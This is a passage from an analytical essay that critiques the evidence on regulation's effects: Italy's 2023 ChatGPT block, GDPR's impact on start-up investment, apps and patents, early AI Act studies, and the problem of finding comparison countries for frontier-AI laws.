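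Holidays could distort both studies. Kreitmeir and Raschky leave out Good Friday and the weekend, but Thursday 6 April was a public holiday in most of Spain, which would make Italian developers look busier by comparison. They get similar results without Spain. They also ran a placebo test on the week before Easter 2022, when ChatGPT did not exist, and they describe its results as insignificant. But for newer users, the 2022 estimate is 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 in the year of the block. The 2022 estimate is imprecise, but it could mean that newer Italian users are simply busier than their peers just before Easter.

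Another placebo test raises doubts about the improvement in quality. Kreitmeir and Raschky ran the analysis as if the block had started a week early, and Italian developers' proposed changes appeared to be accepted less often in the last week before the real block. Part of the later rise in acceptance may therefore be a recovery from a poor week.

The fourth week of the block included 25 April, a national holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. Bonabi and colleagues adjust for the holiday, but it fell on a Tuesday, and they don't adjust for people who also took the Monday off. In their model, one working day accounts for about 7 percent of a week's output, so long weekends could explain a good part of that week's fall.

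All three papers also calculate their margins of error from thousands of individual users, although only one country was treated. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than they report, which makes it less surprising that two of them found significant effects in opposite directions. The GitHub evidence rules out a collapse in Italian programming, but it does not establish whether the block raised or reduced output.

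### Share prices and financial analysts

Bertomeu and colleagues studied stock prices, which should reflect what investors expect an event to cost companies. They compared 228 Italian companies with 228 companies of similar size, profitability and industry elsewhere in the EU and in Britain. They classed companies in information and in professional, scientific and technical services as highly exposed to generative AI, because chatbots can help with many of their staff's tasks.

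Between 31 March and 28 April, the exposed Italian companies underperformed by 8.7 percent (about 9 in the abstract). This is the gap in returns between exposed and other companies in Italy, minus the same gap among the matched companies abroad. Exposed companies abroad did 4.7 percent better than the others there, which accounts for more than half of the 8.7 percent. The calculation is a valid difference-in-differences, but it assumes that Italy's exposed companies would have outperformed by the same amount without the ban. Other definitions of vulnerable companies, including young and small ones, gave figures between 6.8 and 9.2 percent. The Italian market as a whole showed no clear reaction.

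The 8.7 percent effect is too large to be explained by the loss of ChatGPT for a month. A company worth 15 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.6 percent of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Investors did not know on 31 March how long the block would last, but by 6 April people widely expected OpenAI to restore the service. The exposed companies' shares also did not recover in the two months after OpenAI restored it. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the block may have damaged confidence in these companies' long-run prospects, perhaps because of uncertainty about regulation. In that case, the effect mostly reflects investors' fear of future rules. It could also reflect unrelated news about a few large Italian companies, because the calculation gives more weight to companies with a higher market value.

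Exposed companies might react more strongly to any bad news about Italy. The researchers tested this alternative explanation by checking what happened when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt in August 2022. The exposed companies did not underperform then. Placebo tests on many ordinary months would be more informative.

Italy's ban could also have affected the comparison companies. Regulators in France, Spain and Germany announced their own investigations of ChatGPT during April, and investors may have feared more blocks. If so, the estimate for Italy would be too small. Bertomeu and colleagues found similar results when they used only British companies for comparison.

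Their study of financial analysts has a better design. It covers 177 analysts, about a third of them based in Italy, who follow 112 Italian companies. It compares analysts inside and outside Italy who follow the same company in the same month, so news about the company affects both groups. During the block, the chance that analysts in Italy issued any forecast for a company in a given month fell by 10.9 percentage points relative to analysts abroad.

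Italian holidays in April could produce a similar drop, but the published version of the paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), makes this explanation less likely. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used software that detects AI-generated text and found that analysts in Italy used less AI during the block. The effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more AI-generated, and a holiday would not affect those analysts more than others. This is the most convincing evidence that the block changed anyone's work. The published abstract does not mention the fall in share prices.

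### Who really lost access

OpenAI blocked users by their internet addresses, which are easy to disguise. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user in Milan appear to be in another country, and the Tor network hides a user's location by passing traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers.

In both versions of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a synthetic control built from other EU countries. On 3 April, the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher in Italy than in the synthetic control, on an index that Google scales separately for each country. The gap faded over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points that are harder for websites to recognise, rose by about 9 percent over the week, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. These figures show that people tried to get round the block but don't measure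 how many succeeded. *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024), an analysis of about 15,000 posts on the social network X, found users helping one another get access to ChatGPT.

Some of the people who count as treated in these studies therefore still had ChatGPT, and many others had never used it. If $u$ is the share of developers who were using ChatGPT, $c$ is the share of those users who got round the block, and $e$ is the effect on someone who really lost access, then

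$$\text{average effect} = u\,(1-c)\,e$$

Suppose half of Italian developers used ChatGPT and a quarter of those users got round the block. Then 37.5 percent of developers lost access, and an average fall of 6.4 percent across all developers means the output of those who lost access fell by about 17 percent. If only a fifth used it and half of those got round the block, 10 percent lost access, and their output would have to have fallen by 64 percent, which is hard to believe. The GitHub studies did not measure either share, so their results do not show how much the tool helped the people who used it.

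Bonabi and colleagues, like Kreitmeir and Raschky, argue that their estimates are too small because some people got round the block. This argument holds only if getting round it took no time or effort. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper attributed the whole drop in output to the time people spent looking for a way round the block. If that is right, the drop measures the disruption and not the value of ChatGPT.

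To check whether VPNs affected their results, Bonabi and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the first week of the block, when they assumed that few people had a VPN. But Italian searches for VPNs peaked that week, so the check does little to rule out an effect from VPNs.

Developers could also switch to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types and remained available in Italy. Bonabi and colleagues found similar falls in projects whether or not Copilot supported their programming languages, so there is no sign that many people switched to it. The papers disagree about whether other chatbots were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Italians could still use Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, but Bonabi and colleagues give later European launch dates for both, and Bertomeu and colleagues confirm the date for Bard.

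A national block probably restricts employees more than people working on their own. Bertomeu and colleagues note that large companies often forbid VPNs on their networks, while many open-source programmers work independently. Office workers could therefore lose more than GitHub users, even if both groups found ChatGPT equally useful.

The problem also arises outside Italy. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) describes a classifier trained to recognise scientific abstracts that ChatGPT had polished. When applied to preprints from many countries, the classifier indicated more use of ChatGPT in countries that prohibited it. The result shows that a legal prohibition is a poor measure of who has access, but prohibition did not necessarily increase use, because scientists in those countries may need more help with written English.

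Kikuchi (2024), in *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models*, used internet censorship data to study whether Italians could reach websites during the block. He dates the block from 27 March to 11 April, but both dates are wrong, so his estimates mix days with and without access.

### The privacy aim

All of these studies measure the effects of losing access to ChatGPT. The Garante wanted to protect personal data, and none of the outcomes, from code to share prices, shows whether it succeeded.

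The order led OpenAI to publish a privacy notice and introduce the right to object to training. The regulator later fined the company €15 million and required it to run a six-month public information campaign. The order's effect on data that OpenAI had already used is less clear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains that the order applied to the ChatGPT service, but the disputed data had already shaped the underlying model during training. OpenAI did not say publicly whether it had removed or isolated that data.

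Comparing Italy with its neighbours would not help much here because the effects spilled over. OpenAI gave people throughout Europe the right to object, although only Italy lost access to the chatbot.

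## Studies of EU digital law: investment, patents and adoption

Italy's block on ChatGPT began overnight and lasted four weeks. A European Union law takes years to pass and then stays in force, so evaluators get a longer record but no obvious starting day. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Italy's regulator was enforcing, has the longest record. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it became enforceable on 25 May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal ground, such as consent, to handle personal data. People can ask to see, correct or erase what a company holds on them, and fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. The European Commission proposed the newer Artificial Intelligence Act in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024.

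### Funding for European start-ups

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) published *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* within six months of the law's enforcement date in May 2018. They applied difference-in-differences to 21,726 venture deals (rounds in which a technology company raises money from investors) made in 24 EU countries and the United States between July 2017 and September 2018. After May 2018, the number of deals per week in the EU fell by 17.6 percent relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent. They also estimated that young companies lost between 3,604 and 29,819 jobs as a result, a wide range, as we would expect from four months of data after enforcement.

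The version that *Marketing Science* published in 2021 covers January 2014 to April 2019 and adds a second database. The estimated fall in deals grew to 26.1 percent, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. This increase is surprising because the effect was larger in the first six months than in the next six, so adding later months should have reduced the estimate.

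The longer baseline may explain the increase. The 2018 paper's baseline began more than a year after the EU adopted the law, when some investors may already have been holding back. The published article, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, reports negative effects between adoption and enforcement, though considerably smaller ones. Data starting in 2014 cover two years before adoption, so an estimate based on them can include this early reaction. The second database and the switch from weekly to monthly counts could also have changed the figure.

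The result could reflect events in the United States, which cut its corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent at the start of 2018. If the cut increased American investment, Europe would have fallen behind even without a privacy law. But comparing the EU with the rest of the world gave much the same result, which makes a purely American cause less likely. Spillover could still exaggerate the effect, because each deal that investors moved from Europe to America would count as both a European loss and an American gain.

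A shock that hit only Europe would show up in both comparisons, and having thousands of deals doesn't help rule one out, because the law applied to the whole EU at once. Differences between European companies are more useful. If GDPR caused the fall, deals should have fallen most for companies that rely on personal data. Their deals fell by about 31 percent, compared with 26.1 percent for all ventures. The gap is in the expected direction but modest. Unless data-related ventures accounted for about five in every six deals, the others must have lost deals too. GDPR could have caused those losses as well, since most companies hold some personal data, but so could a general weakness in European investment.

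Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, compared American and European investors. EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63 percent relative to deals in American ventures. The fall for European investors was 12.98 percent, which was not statistically significant. Joint deals between the two groups became about 37 percent more likely, mostly because Americans joined as junior partners.

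This fits the explanation that GDPR made European start-ups harder for outsiders to judge. Many start-ups depend on platforms such as Google's and Apple's, many of which did not announce how they would comply until around the enforcement date. A local partner could help an American investor work out what the platforms' plans meant for a start-up. A boom in America could also have drawn American investors home, but would not obviously have made them keener to invest alongside Europeans.

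### The apps that disappeared

A comparison is harder to find for mobile apps, because GDPR covers any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever it is based. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, therefore relied mainly on changes over time. They followed 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Over a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the entry rate of new apps fell by 47.2 percent. Using a model of the app market, and attributing the whole fall in entry to GDPR, they estimated that the lower entry rate would eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by 32 percent.

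A reply published by the University of Oxford (2022) proposed another cause for the decline in apps. In December 2017 Google announced a minimum technical standard for apps, then removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time in the store's ten years. The number of apps fell by 116,654 in one day in late March 2018 and by another half a million by the end of April. It held steady until 19 May, then fell by another 750,000 by October. Nearly half of the decline therefore came before GDPR took effect. Janßen and colleagues used quarterly records, which combine the removals of April and late May.

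The Oxford researchers also treated Apple's App Store as a control group, since the number of apps there did not change between the first and second quarters of 2018. But GDPR applied to Apple's developers too, so the App Store cannot show what would have happened without the law. The App Store also had fewer neglected apps to lose, because Apple charges developers $99 a year and regularly removes outdated apps, while Google charges $25 once. An abandoned app that left Google's store in 2018 because of a new legal risk would probably have left Apple's years earlier.

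Google's removal of old apps does less to explain why fewer new ones arrived. The Oxford researchers suggest that stricter automatic review was keeping out clones and other poor-quality apps. If so, the number of successful new apps should have fallen less. But it fell by more than 40 percent, according to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary by the NBER, the American research organisation that issued the paper. This supports GDPR as an explanation, though some clones may have been popular, and Google also changed its search rankings in 2018, which affected what people installed.

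Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business. GDPR very probably led developers to remove some apps, but the figures for the whole store cannot separate its effect from Google's.

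### Patents before and after the AI Act

Tomić and Dragičević tested whether GDPR, the European Green Deal (a climate programme) and the AI Act had reduced innovation, using 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. For AI, they counted about 102,000 applications in the classes for neural networks, knowledge systems and machine learning. For GDPR, they used about 120,000 in computer security and cryptography, where they expected to find privacy technology.

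They also repeated the analysis with a quality filter, which keeps only patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three. The growth rates compare average yearly applications before and after each law:

| | EU | United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy patents, 2015–17 to 2019–22 | +22.6% | +47.4% | +40.4% |
| Privacy patents, filtered | +70.9% | +44.2% | – |
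| AI patents, 2016–20 to 2021 | +97.9% | +78.6% | +102.3% |
| AI patents, filtered | +126.7% | +104.9% | – |

AI patenting grew greatly everywhere. The EU's growth was 19 percentage points higher than America's but 4 points lower than the rest of the world's, so Europe looks ahead or slightly behind depending on the comparison.

Tomić and Dragičević built a synthetic control for the EU from a donor pool of eleven countries: the United States, Japan, South Korea, China, Switzerland, Israel, Canada, Australia, Britain, Norway and Taiwan. The rounded weights were 50 percent for the United States, 22 percent for Britain, 19 percent for South Korea and 10 percent for Switzerland. In 2021 the EU's AI patent share was 3.8 percentage points higher than the synthetic control's.

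In the placebo test the EU ranked 7th of 12, which gives a p-value of 0.583. Counting from the other end, it ranked 6th, which gives 0.5. The EU's result was therefore in the middle of the results for countries that had no such law. Even ranking first would have given a p-value of 0.083, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The blend was also too inaccurate to detect an effect as small as the 3.8 points estimated for AI. Before 2021 it typically differed from the EU's actual share by 0.050, which is 5 percentage points if the fit and the estimate are on the same scale. They appear to be, because the typical gap for green patents was 0.122 before the policy, and Tomić and Dragičević attribute the estimated effect of 12.4 points to a difference that already existed.

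The bigger problem is that Tomić and Dragičević count the AI Act from 2021, when the Commission proposed it, and have no data after that year. The proposal came in April, companies that applied for patents in 2021 had often begun the research earlier, and no company yet had any duties under the Act. The result therefore can't show whether the Act helped or harmed innovation. Tomić and Dragičević accept that a single year prevents stronger claims, but they still conclude in their abstract that the EU's laws "fostered innovation growth" when combined with industrial policy.

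Applications to the European Patent Office are also an imperfect measure of a European law's effect, because companies file them to protect their inventions in the European market. If the prospect of regulation made that market less attractive to American companies, they might file fewer applications, and the EU would seem to do better by comparison.

The quality filter reverses the result for GDPR. The EU's privacy patents grew by 25 points less than America's without the filter, but by 27 points more with it. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that the law discouraged low-value patents while the number of valuable ones continued to grow.

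However, the filter measures how international a team is, not how good its invention is. It admits a team of engineers from Munich, Lyon and Eindhoven but excludes one from Boston, Austin and Seattle. The EU often requires the research it funds to include partners from several countries, so international teams could have become more common without GDPR. The synthetic control for GDPR gives a result in the opposite direction from the filtered figures. It puts the EU 4.6 points below a blend of the United States and Japan, but the EU's gap ranked only 3rd of 12, with a p-value of 0.25.

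Tomić and Dragičević also kept a running total of official EU documents on each subject. For AI and privacy, this total predicted patents better than the year of the law did, and they infer that companies respond to the signals that come before a law. But a running total can only rise, and AI patenting was rising too. Officials also had more reason to write about AI as the technology improved, so the increase in patents may have come first. One of the paper's placebo tests is another reason for caution, because GDPR appears to affect green patents (t = 2.29), which is very hard to believe.

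The evidence on research spending is less reassuring than Tomić and Dragičević suggest. They write that the gap between American and EU spending widened steadily, from 0.82 percent of GDP in 2005 to 1.40 percent in 2023, and did not accelerate when any of the laws arrived. But their own averages for 2015–17 are 2.78 percent for the United States and 1.98 percent for the EU, a gap of 0.80, so almost all of the widening came later. EU spending rose after 2017, but American spending rose much faster. The timing is therefore no argument against the view that GDPR held Europe back, though it doesn't show that GDPR did so, since the American technology industry had other reasons to spend more.

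The paper also attributes only about 2 percent of the spending gap to regulation. That estimate uses an index of how strictly countries regulate markets in general, so it provides little evidence about GDPR or the AI Act.

### Medical devices and business adoption

Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, studied regulatory approvals, patent filings and venture funding for healthcare AI products over six years. Their sources included the American medicines regulator and a register of health AI products. They found no sustained, statistically significant change after the Act's announcement in any source except the OECD's data. In that data, the averages of EU and non-EU countries differed, but the difference may have existed before the announcement.

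This is some evidence against predictions that the announcement alone would keep new devices out of Europe. It is much less informative about the effects of the Act's duties, because the requirements for high-risk AI don't apply to medical devices that need an outside assessment until August 2028, more than seven years after the Commission's proposal.

A stricter EU regulation on medical devices in general began to apply in May 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Any fall in approvals after that spring could have come from either the regulation or the proposal.

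A much larger estimate comes from *AI in Business* (Ion, 2025), a master's thesis at Central European University in Vienna. Ion compared France, which is subject to the AI Act, with Britain, which has no comparable law. Treating 2024 as the Act's first year, she estimated that it lowered the share of French businesses using AI by 35 percentage points (p = 0.089). She urges caution because she had only one year of data under the Act.

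The size of the estimate is a reason to doubt it. The Act could have reduced adoption by 35 points only if at least 35 percent of French businesses would have used AI without it. Britain's statistics office, which Ion cites, found that only 15 percent of British businesses were using AI in September 2024. Her adoption figures come from a dataset that a junior data analyst posted on Kaggle, a website for sharing data, and they may measure something quite different.

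The sign of the estimate also depends on the control variables. Without them the estimate is positive, because in this dataset adoption rose in France and fell in Britain. It turns negative after Ion adjusts for three scores from an index of how ready governments are for AI. One of these scores partly reflects how good a country's AI rules are. The AI Act could raise that score, so adjusting for it may remove part of the effect Ion wanted to measure. Each score also has only one value per country per year, so the model fits seven coefficients to about ten combinations of country and year.

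The underlying problem is that the comparison has only two countries, and better data would not solve it. In June 2024 President Macron dissolved the French parliament, and months of political uncertainty followed. Britain elected a new government in July. If French managers postponed their AI projects because of the political crisis, the delay would look like an effect of the AI Act. So would anything that encouraged British managers to invest sooner. A placebo test cannot help, because with one comparison country its smallest possible p-value is 0.5.

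France is also just one of the 27 countries in the EU, and comparing another pair of countries could give a different answer. Ion considered comparing the Netherlands with Switzerland but could not find public data. Tomić and Dragičević also used Britain as a comparison and found that AI patents grew by 87 percent in the EU and by 51 percent in Britain, so the EU looks ahead in their study, whereas it looks far behind in Ion's.

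### Choosing the date of a law

The three studies of the AI Act start the clock at different stages of the law:

| | Start of the policy | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomić and Dragičević | 2021, the proposal | AI patents | +3.8 points, p = 0.583 |
| Graham and Nur Akcan | The announcement | Approvals, patents and funding in healthcare AI | No sustained change in most sources |
| Ion | 2024, entry into force | Share of businesses using AI | −35 points, p = 0.089 |

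None of these studies starts in 2025, when companies first had duties under the AI Act. *Rethinking Health Care Regulatory Sandboxes Under the European Union AI Act* sets out the timetable. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its first provisions applied only from 2 February 2025, and obligations for general-purpose AI models from 2 August 2025. Requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A researcher who used the original date would be testing for the effect of rules that did not yet apply.

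Ion's choice of 2024 is therefore hard to defend as a test of the law's requirements, because French businesses did not have to meet any that year. They may have been preparing to, but some had probably also been preparing in 2023, which she counts as a year without the policy.

The right date depends on the decision under study, as Janßen and colleagues explain for apps. A developer deciding whether to create an app considers years of future revenue, so a law that will apply in two years can already discourage the project. The owner of an existing app has no such reason to act early, because the app keeps earning money and the owner doesn't have to pay for compliance or withdraw it until the law takes effect. The same law can therefore reduce the number of new apps well before it increases the number withdrawn.

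Investors in European start-ups also reacted to GDPR at different times. INFORMS reports that deals for companies selling to consumers fell significantly between the law's adoption and its enforcement, while deals for companies selling to other businesses fell only once it was enforceable. Any single start date for the law's effect would therefore have been wrong for one of the two groups.

An invented example shows how much a study's choice of start date can matter. Suppose a country would have had 100 venture deals a month without a law. The number falls to 96 when the government proposes the law, to 94 when the law enters into force, and to 80 when companies have to comply. The law's full effect is a loss of 20 deals a month. A study that starts at the proposal and ends a year later finds a loss of 4. A study that starts at the entry into force, and uses the months since the proposal as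 its baseline, finds a loss of 2. A study that starts when companies have to comply, and uses the months just before as its baseline, finds a loss of 14.

To capture all 20, a researcher has to compare the period before the proposal with the period after the duties began, leaving out the years in between. For the AI Act this would mean comparing 2020 with late 2025 or 2026. ChatGPT and most of the AI products that businesses now use came out between those dates. The countries would have to stay comparable throughout, which is a much stronger assumption than parallel trends over a year or two.

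The text of a law can also change before it is adopted. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models, and the EU added them during the negotiations. A study that starts in 2021 and ends before those negotiations cannot show how companies responded to the added rules.

### Subsidies adopted alongside the law

The EU was also spending heavily on technology while it wrote the AI Act. Tomić and Dragičević list the €43 billion Chips Act for semiconductors and about €15.3 billion of research funding for digital technology and industry. They tried to estimate the effects of the AI Act and the subsidies separately, but the two were so highly correlated over time (above 0.95) that the estimates became unstable. They therefore treat them as a single package.

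Estimating the law and the subsidies together is sensible, but the results can't separate their effects. A gain of 3 points could come from a law with no effect and subsidies that added 3, or from a law that subtracted 5 and subsidies that added 8. Someone who wants to repeal the law and keep the subsidies needs to know which is true.

The Chips Act is also an unlikely explanation for the patent result, because the EU adopted it in 2023 and the data end in 2021. Subsidies might have helped Europe's AI patents later, but the study contains no evidence of this. In later years, a comparison with the United States would remove part of the effect of the EU subsidies, because the United States passed its own large semiconductor subsidy in 2022.

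Ion describes further French programmes: €2.5 billion of public investment in AI, €560 million for AI education, and a scheme that helps more than 200 small and medium-sized companies adopt the technology. These would tend to raise French adoption and hide any harm from the AI Act. They therefore cannot explain the negative estimate, but they would make a positive one just as hard to interpret.

The AI Act is the same throughout the EU, while national subsidies differ. If AI adoption grew faster in member states that spent more, researchers could use the difference to estimate roughly what the subsidies achieved and subtract this from the total growth. But governments tend to subsidise industries that are already promising, just as England gave larger grants to areas with higher teenage pregnancy rates, so the subsidies could easily look more effective than they were.

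Tomić and Dragičević regard GDPR as a cleaner test because the EU did not pair it with a matching subsidy for privacy technology. But a private company's actions can also confound the test. Google's removal of outdated apps coincided with the law closely enough to spoil the comparison of app figures.

### Costs, innovation and safety

All three studies of the AI Act measure its possible economic costs or its effect on innovation. The Act also aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Patent counts and medical device approvals do not measure whether, for example, an AI system ranks job applicants more fairly or a medical device makes fewer mistakes.

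Some of these outcomes could make a successful law look harmful. If a company withdraws an unreliable diagnostic tool because it cannot meet the Act's requirements, fewer devices reach the market and fewer hospitals use AI. A study of approvals or adoption would count this as a loss, although preventing the use of unreliable tools is one of the Act's purposes. Ion acknowledges that lower adoption could partly reflect businesses giving up harmful uses of AI.

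The studies of venture funding have the same limitation. An investor may avoid a start-up because compliance would be expensive, or because its business depends on using people's data without their consent. Either decision means one fewer deal, but only the first is clearly a loss to society.

In their study of apps, Janßen and colleagues did look at GDPR's intended benefit. They found that apps became less intrusive after the law took effect. But this trend had begun earlier, so part of the improvement would probably have happened without the law.

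## Frontier-AI laws: which countries could serve as a comparison

To test a frontier-AI law, a researcher needs a place where the law applies and a similar place that it does not affect. By December 2026 the EU, California, South Korea and China all had binding rules in force for companies that build or offer advanced AI models, and New York's were about to take effect. Unaffected places are much harder to find, because a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, supply the same models to most of the world.

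### Binding rules in December 2026

| Law | Dates | Main duties | Companies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data. For models with "systemic risk", also risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | Anyone offering such a model in the EU. The Act presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$ computing operations in training |
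| Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the Act | In force 27 July 2026 | Postpones high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Bans AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, from 2 December 2026 | Mainly companies that make or use high-risk systems or image generators |
| California's SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025, in effect 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The framework duty applies only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
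| New York's RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026, in effect 1 January 2027 | Close to California's, but with incident reports within 72 hours and a filed statement of ownership | The same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| South Korea's AI framework act | In effect 22 January 2026 | Tell users about generative AI. For the largest models, assess and reduce risks and monitor incidents | Companies whose AI affects Korean users or markets. The risk duties start at $10^{26}$ operations |
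| China's interim measures on generative AI | In effect 15 August 2023 | Keep output in line with official values, monitor for abnormal content | Services offered to the public in mainland China |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules but left the frontier rules unchanged. Under the amended article, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the chapter on general-purpose models still applies from 2 August 2025. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the regulation did not defer these duties.

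For the first year, however, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these AI Act obligations. Its AI Office spent that year talking with developers about how to comply, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since August 2026, the Commission can demand documents, inspect models, order changes, and impose fines of €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, Stieffatre reported in *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. A researcher could reasonably treat either 2025 or 2026 as the policy's start date, and the choice may affect the result.

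AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the text of California's law, which sets out the duties, and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives the starting date. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the dates for New York's law, and the amending bill published by the New York State Senate sets out the duties.

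These laws differ greatly in strength. A developer with worldwide revenue of $10 billion risks a fine of up to $300 million in the EU and up to $1 million per violation in California. South Korea's maximum is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and its government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A study that recorded only whether a place had a frontier-AI law would treat all of these as the same policy.

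China's measures also have a different purpose. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) describes them as requiring companies to follow "Core Socialist Values" and to avoid content that might disrupt economic or social order. They contain little about the severe risks that the American laws address, such as help with biological weapons. China could therefore serve as a comparison country in a study of duties to manage severe risks, but not in one of controls on what chatbots write.

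### The countries without such a law

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI policies of seven countries and the EU as of August 2026. Britain relied on its existing sector regulators. Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act had no penalties for private companies. Singapore used non-binding guidance, and India combined a data protection law with AI rules that were still being developed. The United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI.

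A placebo test that used only Britain, Japan, Singapore and India as comparison countries could not give a p-value below 0.2. But most other countries have no frontier-AI law either, so a researcher could assemble the nineteen comparison countries needed to reach 0.05.

However, many outcomes would be identical in all nineteen countries. Suppose the outcome is whether the developer of a leading model tested it for dangerous biological knowledge before release. The developer runs that test once, so the outcome is the same for users in London, Tokyo and Delhi. A synthetic control for the EU would fit perfectly both before and after the law, whatever the weights. Every placebo gap would also be zero, so the ratio used to rank the countries would be undefined (zero divided by zero).

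The United States has a similar level of income to the EU and uses the same technology, but it is a poor comparison because the same companies would be under EU law on both sides. US developers have to follow EU law when they sell in Europe. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act* reports that more than 25 companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Since January 2026, the largest of these companies have also had to follow California's law.

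New York is a poor comparison for California in 2026 because California's law also affects New York. When a developer publishes a safety framework for California, it puts it on a website that New Yorkers can read. The states are otherwise well matched. Both are large and rich, and New York's legislature chose a similar law that starts on 1 January 2027, so politics are unlikely to explain a difference between them. By that date, the developers New York's law covers will already have spent a year under almost the same rules. The law could still speed up incident reports, but it will change little else. If researchers find no effect in New York, that will be poor evidence about whether frontier-AI laws work.

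These laws can also affect countries far from the AI industry. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) explains that the AI Act can apply to a company anywhere if people in the EU use what its AI system produces, such as a credit score that a firm in Lagos calculates for a European bank. Companies that the Act doesn't cover may still have to meet some of its requirements because a European customer writes them into a contract.

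### How one place's law spreads to others

When companies or governments elsewhere adopt the EU's rules, people often call it the *Brussels effect*, a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) describes two forms of it. In the *de facto* form, companies apply the EU's standard worldwide because making one product that is legal everywhere is cheaper than making two versions. In the *de jure* form, other governments copy the EU's law.

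The *de jure* form, in which another government copies the law, is easier for a researcher to handle because the copied law has a date. GDPR inspired California's privacy act of 2018 and Brazil's data protection law of 2020, so a study of GDPR can drop both places from the comparison once their own laws begin. American states are also copying each other's AI laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that California's governor called the law a blueprint for other states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York then replaced its definition of a large developer, based on computing power, with a revenue threshold identical to California's.

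The *de facto* form has no such date, and it changes outcomes in countries that have passed no law. If a law changes an outcome by $e$ in the country that adopted it, and a share $s$ of that change also reaches the comparison country, difference-in-differences gives

$$\text{estimated effect} = e - s\,e = (1-s)\,e$$

Suppose an EU law leads developers to run six more safety tests on each model. If they run three of the six on models for other markets, $s$ is one half and the estimate is three. If they sell the same tested model everywhere, $s$ is 1 and the estimate is zero. The estimate would also be zero if the law had led to no extra tests, so a zero estimate cannot show whether the law changed the whole industry or had no effect. The radio advertisements that reached Scotland and Wales raised the same problem, but they were only a small part of England's strategy.

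GDPR provides evidence that this kind of spillover is plausible. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from twelve months before GDPR became enforceable until six months afterwards, and counted how often each one contacted outside companies that provide services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Websites cut these contacts substantially, even those that GDPR did not legally bind. The cuts were largest among less popular websites and where the contacts involved collecting personal data.

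If GDPR caused the fall outside the EU, a study that used websites there as its comparison would have subtracted part of the law's effect and made the law look weaker than it was. But in March 2018, two months before GDPR became enforceable, newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. If that scandal made website owners everywhere more careful, the fall outside the EU was partly a shared trend, and subtracting that part would be right. Both probably contributed, and the size of the fall cannot show how much each did.

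Crum doubts that the AI Act will spread as GDPR did. Governments are still unsure what AI's risks are, so he expects them to try different approaches and learn from one another. He also thinks the Act is too procedural and open-ended to serve as a world standard, and that a few giant companies may not come to dominate the AI market. He wrote this in August 2025 and considered it too early to test the question empirically.

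His argument about the market seems weak for frontier models, which only a few companies can afford to train. A frontier model is also harder to split into national versions than a website. A website can show European visitors a different page, but training a second model for Europe would be very expensive. I therefore expect rules about how developers train and test models to spill over more than GDPR, and rules about what users see to spill over less.

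### An export control that cut off Americans too

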